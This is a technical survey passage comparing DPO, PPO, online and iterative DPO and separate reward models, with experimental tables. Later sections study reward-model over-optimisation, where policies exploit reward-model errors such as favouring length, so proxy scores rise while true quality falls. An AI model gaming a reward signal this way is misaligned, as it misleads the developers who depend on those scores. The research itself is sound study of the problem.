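*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example of poor coverage. A prompt has three possible responses. The reference policy generates the first half the time, the second half the time, and the third never. The data contains only one comparison, which ranks the first response above the second.

| Policy | First response | Second response | Third response |
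|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's result | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A policy minimises the DPO loss if it never writes the second response and sometimes writes the first, however often it writes the third. PPO can't produce the policy in the middle row, because the KL penalty is infinite for any policy that sometimes writes a response the reference never writes.

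Xu and colleagues also prove more generally that every policy that is optimal for a best-fitting reward model minimises the DPO loss, but some policies that minimise the DPO loss are not optimal for any such reward model. The proof shows which results are possible, not which ones training will produce. Neural networks also never give a response a probability of exactly zero, so real cases are less extreme.

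To see what training produces in practice, the team used small networks with eight prompts and eight responses, and preference data for only some of the pairs. DPO raised the probability of one response absent from the data, from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some missing responses, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probabilities low. That penalty is an average over the policy's own responses, so estimating it directly requires fresh samples.

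### The same loss with old and fresh responses

Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained offline and online policies with the same loss and changed only where the responses came from. They used IPO, a relative of DPO whose loss has a finite target. They relabelled four public datasets using a preference model with 11 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained the offline policy directly on these labels. For the online policy, they trained a smaller preference model on the same labels and used it to label new pairs of responses from the current policy. Both policies had 770 million parameters, and the researchers used the large preference model for the final comparisons.

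At the same KL divergence from the starting policy, the online version generally won more comparisons on all four datasets, and its best results were better. Its lead was larger for summaries and helpful dialogue than for harmless dialogue and Chat Arena, a collection of side-by-side chatbot comparisons. The design favoured the offline version, which received the judge's own labels instead of a smaller model's imitation of them. The team also tried many configurations for the offline version but used one fixed configuration for the online version.

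They then tested several explanations. The first was that online training covers a wider variety of responses. They saved every labelled pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained a new policy on them offline, so only the order differed. This policy did little better than one trained on the original data, except on Chat Arena, where it came close to the online result. So variety alone doesn't explain the gap, and the policy has to train on the responses while it is likely to write them.

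Poor responses in the original data didn't explain the gap either. The team generated new pairs with the finished online policy, which wrote very good responses, and trained an offline policy on them. The offline policy barely improved on the starting policy and did far worse than the model that wrote its training data. A likely reason is again coverage, since comparing two excellent responses gives little information about the mediocre ones the starting policy writes. Offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting policy.

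Next, the team considered whether the separate preference model is a better judge than a policy trained with DPO or IPO. It was more accurate, scoring roughly 70% to 90% on its training data, while offline policies peaked at about 70%. But offline policies that classified pairs more accurately didn't write better responses. Online policies wrote better responses than offline ones even though they picked the preferred response in the fixed dataset no more often than chance, so learning to rank old responses is evidently a different skill from learning to write good new ones.

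Tang and colleagues also replaced IPO with plain imitation of the better response in each pair, which doesn't penalise the worse one. Online training still did better except on Chat Arena. But with this loss, the shuffled online data worked about as well as the real online run, so a wider variety of responses does seem to explain the gap here. How much the order of the data matters may therefore depend on the loss.

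Larger policies, with 3 and 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap only slowly. In two of the three tasks, the policies trained on shuffled data caught up faster as size increased. Today's models are far larger than any in this experiment, so the order of the data could matter less for them.

Fresh responses should help least when the old data already contain the responses that the reward model scores highest. Tang and colleagues report that Tajwar and colleagues (2024) found no clear gain from online training in that case. This could also explain the small differences on Chat Arena, though neither team tested it there.

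### How fresh the responses need to be

Keeping the data perfectly fresh slows training, because it must wait for new responses after every update. Tang and colleagues found that some delay does no harm. Performance stayed the same when they shuffled the online data slightly, and fell sharply only with heavier shuffling.

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of delay on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by varying the number of policy updates between refreshes of the model that writes the responses. They included GRPO as an established online method. For mathematics, a program checked the answers. For general instructions, they used prompts that real users had sent to ChatGPT. A public reward model scored the responses to these prompts, and DPO trained on the best and worst response to each.

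| Training | Competition mathematics (Math500) | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 39.4 |
| DPO, refresh every 100 updates | 58.9 | — | — |
| DPO, refresh every 10 updates | 57.2 | 81.6 | 61.1 |
| DPO, refresh every 5 updates | — | 78.7 | 58.5 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 62.8 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 59.1 |

*Accuracy in per cent for mathematics; scores from a GPT-4 judge for the two tests of general instructions.*

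Offline DPO achieved a little over half of online DPO's gain in mathematics, a little under half on AlpacaEval and about a quarter on Arena-Hard. This is unusually clean evidence that fresh responses help. Both versions trained on the model's own responses, labelled by the same program or reward model, so a better judge or someone else's writing style can't explain the difference. But the offline version's responses all came from the model as it was before training.

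In mathematics, a policy trained on responses up to 100 updates old did as well as one trained on new responses at every update, within a margin of error of more than one point. Refreshing the responses less often saves time because many machines can generate them in parallel without waiting for training to finish.

Online DPO and GRPO also scored similarly, although online DPO learns from pairs of responses and GRPO learns from scores. Which one led on general instructions depended on the judge. With GPT-4o as the judge instead of the older GPT-4, GRPO led on Arena-Hard by 54.3 to 50.4 and online DPO led on AlpacaEval by 60.1 to 55.0. In these tests, how recently the policy had generated the responses mattered more than which of the two losses it was trained with.

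In some settings, the team updated DPO's reference policy whenever it refreshed the model that generated the responses. The policy could then move further from its starting point than a fixed reference would have allowed, so part of the gain may come from that extra movement rather than from the fresh answers.

### Repeated rounds of DPO

Supporters of DPO can accept all this and still avoid PPO. If stale responses are the problem, a developer can train with DPO, generate new responses, label them with a reward model and train again, with each round still a simple offline job.

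Xu and colleagues tested this with Llama 2 7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness. They started from a model trained on Alpaca, a different instruction dataset, so its responses were unlike those in the preference data. They evaluated the results with models released with SafeRLHF.

| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on Alpaca | 41.6% | −2.62 |
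| Offline DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| Offline DPO, after fine-tuning on the dataset's safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 99.7% | −3.27 |
| Iterative DPO, round 4 | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |

Two rounds of iterative DPO were enough to match PPO on safety. Offline DPO did nearly as well without any new responses, reaching 95.8% once the team had removed the pairs in which both responses were safe or both were unsafe. But neither approach came close to PPO on helpfulness. Iterative DPO and PPO both learned from the policy's own responses, judged by a learned reward model, so stale responses can't be the main reason iterative DPO was less helpful.

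On Anthropic's dialogues, the same team found a smaller gap. A reward model not used in training gave average scores of 0.611 to offline DPO, 0.678 to iterative DPO and 0.718 to PPO, so iterative DPO closed about 60% of PPO's lead over offline DPO. GPT-4 preferred PPO's responses to iterative DPO's in 36% of comparisons and iterative DPO's in 28%, with the rest tied.

DPO did much worse on programming. On CodeContests, a set of difficult competition problems, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% of the test problems after supervised fine-tuning. PPO raised this to 22.4%, while iterative DPO lowered it to 3.2%. With offline DPO, the model solved none and often wrote meaningless fragments of code. On APPS, another set of programming problems, iterative DPO also did worse than supervised fine-tuning at every model size. Test cases provided the feedback, so a faulty reward model can't explain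 these results.

The APPS result is not a fair test of fresh responses, however. When the starting model failed to write any correct program, as it often did, the team used a solution from the dataset as the preferred response, so in many pairs only the rejected response came from the model. Lanchantin and colleagues instead skipped problems without both a right and a wrong answer, refreshed the responses far more often, and got good results from DPO in mathematics. Tuning matters too. With a batch size of 64, Xu and colleagues' first version of PPO solved only 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems, compared with 38.6% for supervised fine-tuning. It reached 44.4% after they normalised the advantages, used larger batches and slowly updated the reference policy towards the trained one. Iterative DPO might also have improved with more tuning.

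Zhang and colleagues revisited the question in 2026 with a controlled test on the Anthropic dialogues. They used a reward model built from Mistral-7B to provide the labels and evaluate the results. Offline DPO and iterative DPO started with the same data and the same 2.8-billion-parameter model. The table averages each policy's win rates against the starting model's responses and against the preferred responses in the dataset.

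| Training | Accurate labels | 30% of labels flipped | 45% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 41.2% | 40.9% | 19.3% |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 61.8% | 44.2% | 12.8% |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% |

With accurate labels, iterative DPO overtook offline DPO only in the third round, and it took 2.7 hours instead of 0.9. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of iterative DPO's lead to the separate preference model that labels the new responses. To support this, they trained another policy on the original responses, using that model's estimated probabilities alongside the recorded choices. This policy won 68.0% of the time, achieving about half of the improvement without any new responses.

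The separate model can't be the whole explanation, because the same model labelled both Tang and colleagues' shuffled data and their online run, and the policy trained on the shuffled data still did worse on most tasks. Lanchantin and colleagues' offline policy also learned from a separate judge.

Fresh responses did harm when 45% of the labels were flipped, as the last column of the table shows. The preference model had almost nothing to learn from, and each round of iterative DPO trained the policy on more of that model's mistakes. Offline DPO also did worse, but it used the bad labels only once.

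## Whether a separate reward model helps

Zhang and colleagues' result suggests that a separate reward model can improve a policy even without new responses. The reward model adds no information to the comparisons it was trained on, so its advantage must come from how it learns from them.

### When the two methods give the same policy

DPO has the same optimum as two-stage RLHF, which trains a separate reward model, if comparisons are unlimited and the models can represent both the true reward and the optimal policy. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the two methods can also agree on limited data, regardless of which responses the data cover.

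The proof assumes that the reward model and DPO's implicit reward can represent the same set of functions. Both methods use the Bradley-Terry loss, so on the same data they find the same best-fitting reward. In DPO, this reward is $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the trained policy to the reference, and the trained policy is already optimal for it. The second stage of two-stage RLHF looks for the optimal policy for the same reward, so it returns the policy that DPO found in a single stage.

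The proof also assumes that training finds the exact optimum at every stage and that the policy network can represent the solution. If a separate reward model leads to a better policy, at least one of these assumptions must have failed.

Swamy and colleagues tried to meet the assumptions in an experiment with Pythia models and Reddit summaries. The reward model started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint as the policy, learned from the same comparisons and had one extra output layer. The policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model picked the best and worst, and the policy trained on these pairs with DPO. With GPT-4o as the judge, the resulting summaries had a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher than those from offline DPO. The same procedure also improved a policy that had already been trained with DPO, without any new human labels.

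### Judging may be easier to learn than writing

Swamy and colleagues explain the gap by arguing that recognising a good summary may be easier than writing one, just as checking a completed Sudoku is easier than solving it. If neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, the reward model will find a simple rule that fits the comparisons. The second stage then only has to search the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while DPO searches all policies.

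This may seem to conflict with the DPO derivation, which converts rewards into policies and back. But the two conversions are not equally difficult. Anyone can compute the implicit reward from a policy's probabilities, whereas finding the optimal policy for a reward takes reinforcement learning. A policy writes one token at a time, so it has to take into account how the response is likely to continue. For each possible next token, the optimal policy multiplies the reference probability by $e^{q/\beta}$ and rescales, where

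$$q(y_t) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{rest} \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\big]$$

The average runs over all the ways in which the reference policy might finish the response after that token.

Suppose a response earns a reward of 2 if its conclusion is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $\beta$ is 1. After one opening word, the reference policy reaches the right conclusion half the time, which gives $q = 1.43$. After a different opening word, it reaches the right conclusion a tenth of the time, which gives $q = 0.49$. The optimal policy therefore multiplies the reference policy's odds of the first opening against the second by 2.6. A reward model only has to distinguish right conclusions from wrong ones, but a policy, and therefore DPO's implicit reward, also has to reflect how often each opening leads to a right conclusion.

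If this explanation is correct, the benefit of a reward model should disappear when writing is as simple as judging. The researchers first tested this with two-word summaries, which require hardly any planning ahead. Online DPO improved on offline DPO by about 1% at best. In a second test, they made judging harder by scoring summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a human-written one. A perfect judge would have to know the human-written summary of every post, and anyone who knew those could copy them. Online DPO did not improve on offline DPO in this test.

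They also found that a reward model much smaller than the policy chose the best of several summaries nearly as well as one the same size as the policy, and that a much larger one did no better. This supports the assumption that judging summaries is fairly simple.

However, the results of the two main tests could have other explanations. There are far fewer two-word summaries than long ones, so a fixed dataset covers them better, and offline training should do well for that reason alone. In the ROUGE-L test, a reward model can hardly predict the overlap with a text that isn't in its input, so its labels may have been poor. If the hypothesis is right, the gap should also close with enough human comparisons, but it stayed roughly constant as the researchers increased the share of the dataset they used. They suggest that even the whole dataset is far too small to determine the best policy. That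 is plausible, but it would mean the prediction hasn't been tested.

### The explanations they reject

Swamy and colleagues also looked for evidence against other explanations. They doubt that fresh responses are valuable in themselves, because the reward model's labels add no new information. But the responses might make the existing information easier to use, as Tang and colleagues' test with shuffled data suggests.

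The team almost tripled the number of prompts for online DPO to test whether extra samples make the optimisation easier, but the win rate barely changed. Online DPO also improved a finished DPO policy when all the original comparisons came from a single model, with GPT-4o as the labeller, so the improvement doesn't seem to depend on reward models benefiting more than policies from varied training data.

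Offline methods may also fail to keep the policy close enough to the reference. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes, but cite earlier experiments in which adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO did not close the whole gap. They also point out that both versions of DPO in their own experiments used the same regulariser. The second argument is weak because the DPO loss restrains the policy only on the responses in its training data, and the two versions were trained on different responses.

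Finally, reward models may be more accurate than DPO's implicit reward on unfamiliar responses. The team found that they were, but they were also more accurate on held-out comparisons from the original dataset, so unfamiliar text can't be the root cause of the difference. DPO's implicit reward was more accurate without the reference policy than with it, but still less accurate than the reward model.

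### When a model cannot represent the truth

The equivalence can also fail because one of the models is too limited. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) work out the possible cases in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, assuming unlimited comparisons, exact optimisation and Bradley-Terry preferences. They judge each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

| Reward model can represent the true reward | Policy network can represent the optimal policy | Better method |
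|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Equal, and both optimal |
| Yes | No | Two-stage RLHF, or equal |
| No | Yes | DPO, or equal |
| No | No, and both methods can represent the same rewards | Equal |
| No | No, and one method can represent more rewards | Either |

A small example from their proofs shows how the order can reverse. A prompt has three possible responses, equally likely under the reference policy. The first two have a reward of 2 and the third has a reward of 0. Suppose the policy network treats the third response as a midpoint between the others, so that its log-ratio must always be the average of theirs, apart from a constant. With $\beta = 0.5$, the results are as follows:

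| Policy | First | Second | Third | True reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, restricted policy | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.333 |
| Two-stage RLHF, restricted policy | 0.973 | 0.001 | 0.027 | 1.462 |
| Unrestricted optimum | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.009 | 1.802 |

The restricted policy can't favour both good responses over the bad one. DPO fits the policy to all the comparisons, and judges are indifferent between the two good responses, so the fitted policy treats all three alike. Two-stage RLHF has the true rewards and only needs a policy that scores well, so its policy can produce one good response nearly always and the other almost never.

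When the same restriction applies to the reward model instead of the policy, the best-fitting reward model gives all three responses the same score. Two-stage RLHF therefore stays at the reference policy's value of 1.333, while DPO reaches the optimum of 1.802.

Shi and colleagues argue that a limited policy is the more common problem, because the policy has to represent $q$, the more complicated quantity. This would explain why InstructGPT's reward model could be so much smaller than its largest policy. If they are right, two-stage RLHF should usually do better.

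Their analysis also covers online DPO with true preference labels for fresh responses. Online DPO can't always close the gap when only the policy is limited, but it can beat both two-stage RLHF and offline DPO when the policy and reward model are limited in the same way. In practice, getting these labels would require people to make new comparisons throughout training.

The team tested the predictions with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 and a harmlessness classifier as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. Two-stage RLHF did better than online DPO when only the policy was weakened, but worse when only the reward model or both were weakened.

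The theory is harder to apply to published comparisons. Shi and colleagues cite PPO's win over DPO in Xu and colleagues' experiments as a case with a perfect reward signal, and DPO's win in Rafailov and colleagues' sentiment test as a case with a weak reward model. But nobody had measured beforehand what either model could represent, so the theory is consistent with both results but didn't predict them.

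### When comparisons are scarce

With limited data, what matters is how much each method has to learn. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, study a simple case in which the reward is a weighted sum of known features and the policy's log-probabilities come from another such sum. Let $d_R$ and $d_P$ be the numbers of weights in the reward and the policy, and $n$ the number of comparisons. If both sums can represent the truth, the loss of true reward from limited data scales as

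$$\text{two-stage RLHF: } \sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}, \qquad \text{DPO: } \frac{d_P}{\beta n}$$

Both methods also lose some reward because of the KL penalty. If $\beta$ is set to about $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, the reward DPO loses scales as $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, so the method with fewer weights to learn has the advantage. If the reward needs 100 weights and the policy needs 10,000, DPO needs about 100 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee.

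The advantage can reverse if no weighted sum matches the true reward. Two-stage RLHF then has an error that more data cannot remove. Nika and colleagues show that lowering $\beta$ can shrink the corresponding error in DPO. But a lower $\beta$ also increases $d_P/(\beta n)$, so DPO needs more data to benefit.

Shi and colleagues find that two-stage RLHF can need less data than DPO even when the reward model and the policy have the same number of weights, $d$. In their example, a response has two tokens, and the reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of its features. The optimal policy must also account for what may follow the first token, so it may need all $d$ weights. With $n$ preference pairs, the squared error in the learned reward is at most of order $k \log d / n$ for the reward model and at least of order $d/n$ for DPO. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, these bounds are about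 $69/n$ and $1{,}000/n$, ignoring constants.

In the proof, the reward model reaches the lower error only with a method that searches for the best small set of features, which is usually impractical when there are many features. A practical alternative has a guaranteed error of order $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$. The lower bound for DPO applies only when $n$ is at least about $d^2$, and with that much data the practical method's guarantee is no better than DPO's. The proof also doesn't extend directly to responses of three or more tokens.

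An experiment with the same GPT-2 model somewhat supports the general idea. Shi and colleagues trained reward models and DPO policies on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons of safety or overall quality. The reward models learned the preferences better than the DPO policies did, especially with fewer comparisons.

### Judging unfamiliar responses

In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues left open how well DPO generalises to unfamiliar data compared with an explicit reward model, though their first results suggested little difference. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* with three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. They trained each model both as an explicit reward model and with DPO, and measured how often each version picked the preferred response.

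The explicit reward model and the implicit reward were equally good on held-out comparisons from the training dataset, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in over 90% of experiments, and the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at most. The explicit model also did better when only the prompts changed, from Reddit posts to news articles, and when only the model that wrote the responses changed.

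A few points of difference in a judge's accuracy can matter a great deal if the judge labels the data for further training. Lin and colleagues ran iterative DPO on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, using either an explicit reward model or the DPO policy's implicit reward as the judge.

| Judge | Before training | After offline DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model | 5.9 | 10.1 | 13.6 | 13.9 |
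| Implicit reward | 5.9 | 10.1 | 11.0 | 11.1 |

*Win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, in per cent, adjusted for length.*

After the offline stage, the policy gained 3.8 points with the explicit judge and 1.0 with the implicit one. Both versions trained on fresh responses, so that can't explain the difference. But the judges' training differed in learning rate and number of passes over the data, though Lin and colleagues tuned the settings for each.

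Zhang and colleagues matched the training settings more closely and reached a similar conclusion. On held-out data, the explicit model's estimated preference probabilities were closer to the true ones. It also picked the best and worst of a set of new responses more accurately, at every set size from 2 to 16.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model is less prone to fitting wrong labels. When they flipped labels at random, the DPO policy memorised them completely, while the reward model stayed at chance level. A reward model adds a single output to the network, whereas DPO uses the model's scores for every token in the vocabulary, so the two methods may not have been able to represent the same functions even in experiments that gave them the same network. But a large network with one output could probably memorise random labels too if it trained for long enough, so the test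 may show only that it memorises them more slowly.

Distillation, Zhang and colleagues' method of training on the explicit model's probabilities, also worked well when some labels were wrong. With 30% of labels flipped, its win rate was 59.6%, about 10 points above offline DPO's. With 45% flipped, it was still about 2 points ahead, although iterative DPO had done badly using the same kind of model. In distillation, a probability close to 50% marks a label as doubtful, whereas iterative DPO treats every choice by the model as certain.

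The benefit was smaller in more realistic tests with human-style instructions. Distillation raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score from 15.1% to 17.6% for Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 19.3% for Llama-3-8B. On MT-Bench, which tests multi-turn conversations, distillation scored the same as DPO with both models.

### Costs and other uses

A separate reward model requires another training run. In Zhang and colleagues' controlled test, distillation took 1.55 hours and DPO took 0.92. For a developer with clean labels, plenty of data and a large policy, a small gain may not justify the extra work and another possible source of error. Direct methods often match two-stage RLHF, as they did in Rafailov and colleagues' early experiments.

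However, the developer can reuse a reward model. It can score responses to prompts that nobody has labelled, as in InstructGPT. This doesn't guarantee a better policy, since Swamy and colleagues gained almost nothing from their extra prompts. A reward model can also help to filter preference data, because a pair on which it strongly disagrees with the label may be worth rechecking. And it can monitor DPO training by scoring samples from the policy, which may reveal a decline that doesn't show in the DPO loss. The implicit reward can partly serve these purposes, but Lin and colleagues' results suggest that it will be less reliable on new text. The reward model used for monitoring should not be one that labelled the training data, because the policy may have learned to exploit that model's errors.

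## How each optimiser exploits errors in the reward model

Every optimiser makes high-scoring responses more common. A response can score highly because it is good, because the reward model overrates it, or both, so optimising for high scores also favours overrated responses. This happens even if the reward model overrates responses no more often than it underrates them.

Suppose a response's true quality and the reward model's error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score is their sum, so on average half of a high score is quality and half is error. The response chosen by best-of-16 sampling has an average score of 2.50 but an average true quality of only 1.25. With 1,000 samples, the average score rises to 4.58 and the average quality to 2.29. Drawing more samples therefore widens the gap between score and quality, but still improves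 quality.

Random error of this kind therefore can't explain why quality eventually falls, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) points out. A fall requires errors that grow as the policy moves towards unfamiliar text. In the paper's example, if longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons, the reward model may go on rewarding extra length long after it has stopped helping, and over-optimisation begins when the policy reaches that point.

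The usual training measurements don't show when an optimiser is exploiting errors in the reward model. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes how the training reward keeps climbing while other evaluations peak and then decline. Testing on new prompts with the same reward model doesn't help, because its scores rise there too.

### A large reward model in place of people

Tracking true quality throughout training would take a huge number of human judgements. Gao and colleagues avoided this by using InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n, and scored the results with the gold model.

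With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Two formulas fitted the gold score well. They use $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

$R$ is the gain in gold score over the initial policy. The coefficient $\alpha$ describes how quickly the gold score would rise with $d$ without over-optimisation, and $\beta$ describes how quickly over-optimisation reduces the gain. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL coefficient in the RLHF objective.) Both coefficients depend on the method. Gao and colleagues attribute most of $\beta$ to the reward model's errors on unfamiliar text, whereas ordinary random error lowers $\alpha$.

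Each curve peaks where its derivative is zero. For best-of-n, the peak is at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, where the gain is $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. For reinforcement learning, it is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gain is $\beta d$.

Gao and colleagues show the fitted coefficients only in charts, so the numbers here are illustrative. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, best-of-n peaks at $d = 2$, a divergence of 4 nats (about 147 samples), with a gain of 1. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.24$, reinforcement learning peaks at $d = 4.48$, a divergence of 20 nats, with a gain of 1.08.

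| KL divergence (nats) | $d$ | Gain, best-of-n | Gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.01 |
| 16 | 4 | 0 | 1.07 |
| 25 | 5 | −1.25 | 1.07 |
| 100 | 10 | −15.00 | 0.47 |

*Values of the two formulas with the illustrative coefficients.*

Whatever the coefficients, best-of-n loses all its gain at four times the divergence where that gain peaks, and reinforcement learning does so at about 7.4 times. But the lower half of the best-of-n column is impractical to reach, because a divergence of 16 nats would take about 24 million samples per question.

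Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples (about 10 nats). The formula for reinforcement learning has less support. It can't hold for very small $d$, where its slope becomes infinite, and they chose it because the alternatives fitted or extrapolated worse.

Larger proxies had a lower $\beta$ with both optimisers, so the gold score declined more slowly. More data helped too, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons improved the proxy, but training on the same 2,000 four times did not. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the smaller one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

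Selection can be erratic on a single question, which averages don't show. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 samples, a proxy with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest. Out of 100, its top answer was a remark about tornadoes, which it scored at 0.90 but the gold model scored at −0.34. Out of 30,000, its top answer was a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge, at 0.55 against 0.48. Most people would surely prefer the sponge, so the gold model has errors of its own, and the experiment can't measure the harm they would do.

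### Why equal KL doesn't mean equal optimisation

PPO reached both its peak and its decline at a much higher KL than best-of-n. KL measures all change in a policy, including change unrelated to reward, so the curves don't show that best-of-n over-optimises sooner. For example, a policy that writes "colour" and "color" equally often, and happens to end training writing only "colour", has moved by 0.69 nats without gaining any reward. Best-of-n makes few such changes, because it only reweights responses by rank and its divergence grows roughly with $\log n$. PPO builds each update on the previous one, and without a KL penalty its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

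Gao and colleagues therefore also plotted the gold score against the proxy score, and on that plot the two methods looked much more alike. PPO at first needed a higher proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but it later reached a higher peak gold score. So the choice between them matters somewhat, though not in the way the KL curves suggest. Best-of-n is safer mostly because few developers can generate enough samples to optimise heavily with it.

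The KL penalty, which is meant to prevent over-optimisation, raised the proxy score the policy reached at a given divergence but left the gold score unchanged. A larger penalty only made the policy stop moving earlier, so it worked like ending training early. That is still useful to a developer who doesn't know when to stop. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend heavily on the training settings, and PPO's clip was also restraining the policy in every run.

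### The same decline without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO also over-optimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, the margin loss from SLiC-HF. They tried seven values of $\beta$, the KL coefficient, for each combination of model size and method, and used GPT-4 to compare the resulting summaries with those in the dataset.

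With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference. When $\beta$ allowed a large divergence, most 6.9-billion-parameter models peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. IPO was less prone to this decline and usually stayed closer to the reference, which supports the argument for its finite target. The smallest model moved furthest from the reference and began to decline almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO.

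The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, which has the same shape as the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The results therefore show that quality peaks and then falls, but they give little evidence about the exact curve.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the weakness described earlier, that some policies fit the comparisons perfectly well while favouring responses no judge has seen. The cause can't be the same as in PPO, where the policy writes unfamiliar text and a fixed reward model misjudges it. To check that the problem wasn't specific to language models, Rafailov's team trained a small recurrent network on a single comparison between two sequences of actions. With all three losses, the network shifted substantial probability to sequences outside the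 data. Raheja and Pochhi add that DPO's KL constraint holds only at the optimum and doesn't restrain the policy before it gets there.

Length is an easy feature to exploit. Among the DPO-trained models, response length explained more of the implicit reward in smaller models and in those with a tight KL limit. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a policy with little capacity or a tight KL limit relies on the simplest pattern in the data. Adding a length penalty changed the trade-off between win rate and divergence, but it did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

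A developer can't detect the decline from the training loss or the accuracy of the implicit reward, because neither had a clear relationship with the win rate within each model size. Falling probabilities for the preferred responses weren't a reliable warning either, because the win rate at first improved as they fell.

The experiments include no PPO runs, so they don't show whether DPO over-optimises sooner or later than PPO.

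### When more samples make best-of-n worse

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block et al., 2025) analyses how an inaccurate reward model limits best-of-n. The paper measures this inaccuracy by $\varepsilon^2$, the average squared error on the reference policy's responses. Because this is an average, $\varepsilon$ can be small even when the error on rare responses is large. If the reward model overrates one response in $n$ by $\Delta$ and is otherwise perfect, then $\varepsilon^2 = \Delta^2/n$, so $\Delta = \varepsilon\sqrt{n}$. Best-of-n has about a 63% chance of drawing an overrated response, and may well return it.

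Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05. With 100 samples, the hidden error can be as large as 0.5. With 400 samples, it can be as large as 1, so the reward model may give a score of 1 to an answer whose true reward is 0.

Drawing more samples also makes it likelier that a really good response is among them. The guarantee for best-of-n combines both effects. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its shortfall from a good comparison policy is at most about

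$$\frac{C}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

where $C$ is large if the comparison policy relies on responses that the reference policy rarely writes. With $C = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this bound is lowest at about 54 samples. A developer rarely knows either number, and both vary from prompt to prompt. Huang and colleagues also prove that in some cases best-of-n falls short of the best achievable result whatever the value of $n$, because that one number controls both how widely the method searches and how far it trusts the reward model.

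Their remedy, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two. It samples from a policy whose probabilities are

$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\max\left(0,\ \frac{\hat r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the reward model's score, $\beta$ controls caution, and $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The algorithm first draws $n$ responses to estimate $\lambda$, then draws new responses one at a time and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. More samples make it follow this formula more accurately, but they don't reduce the caution set by $\beta$.

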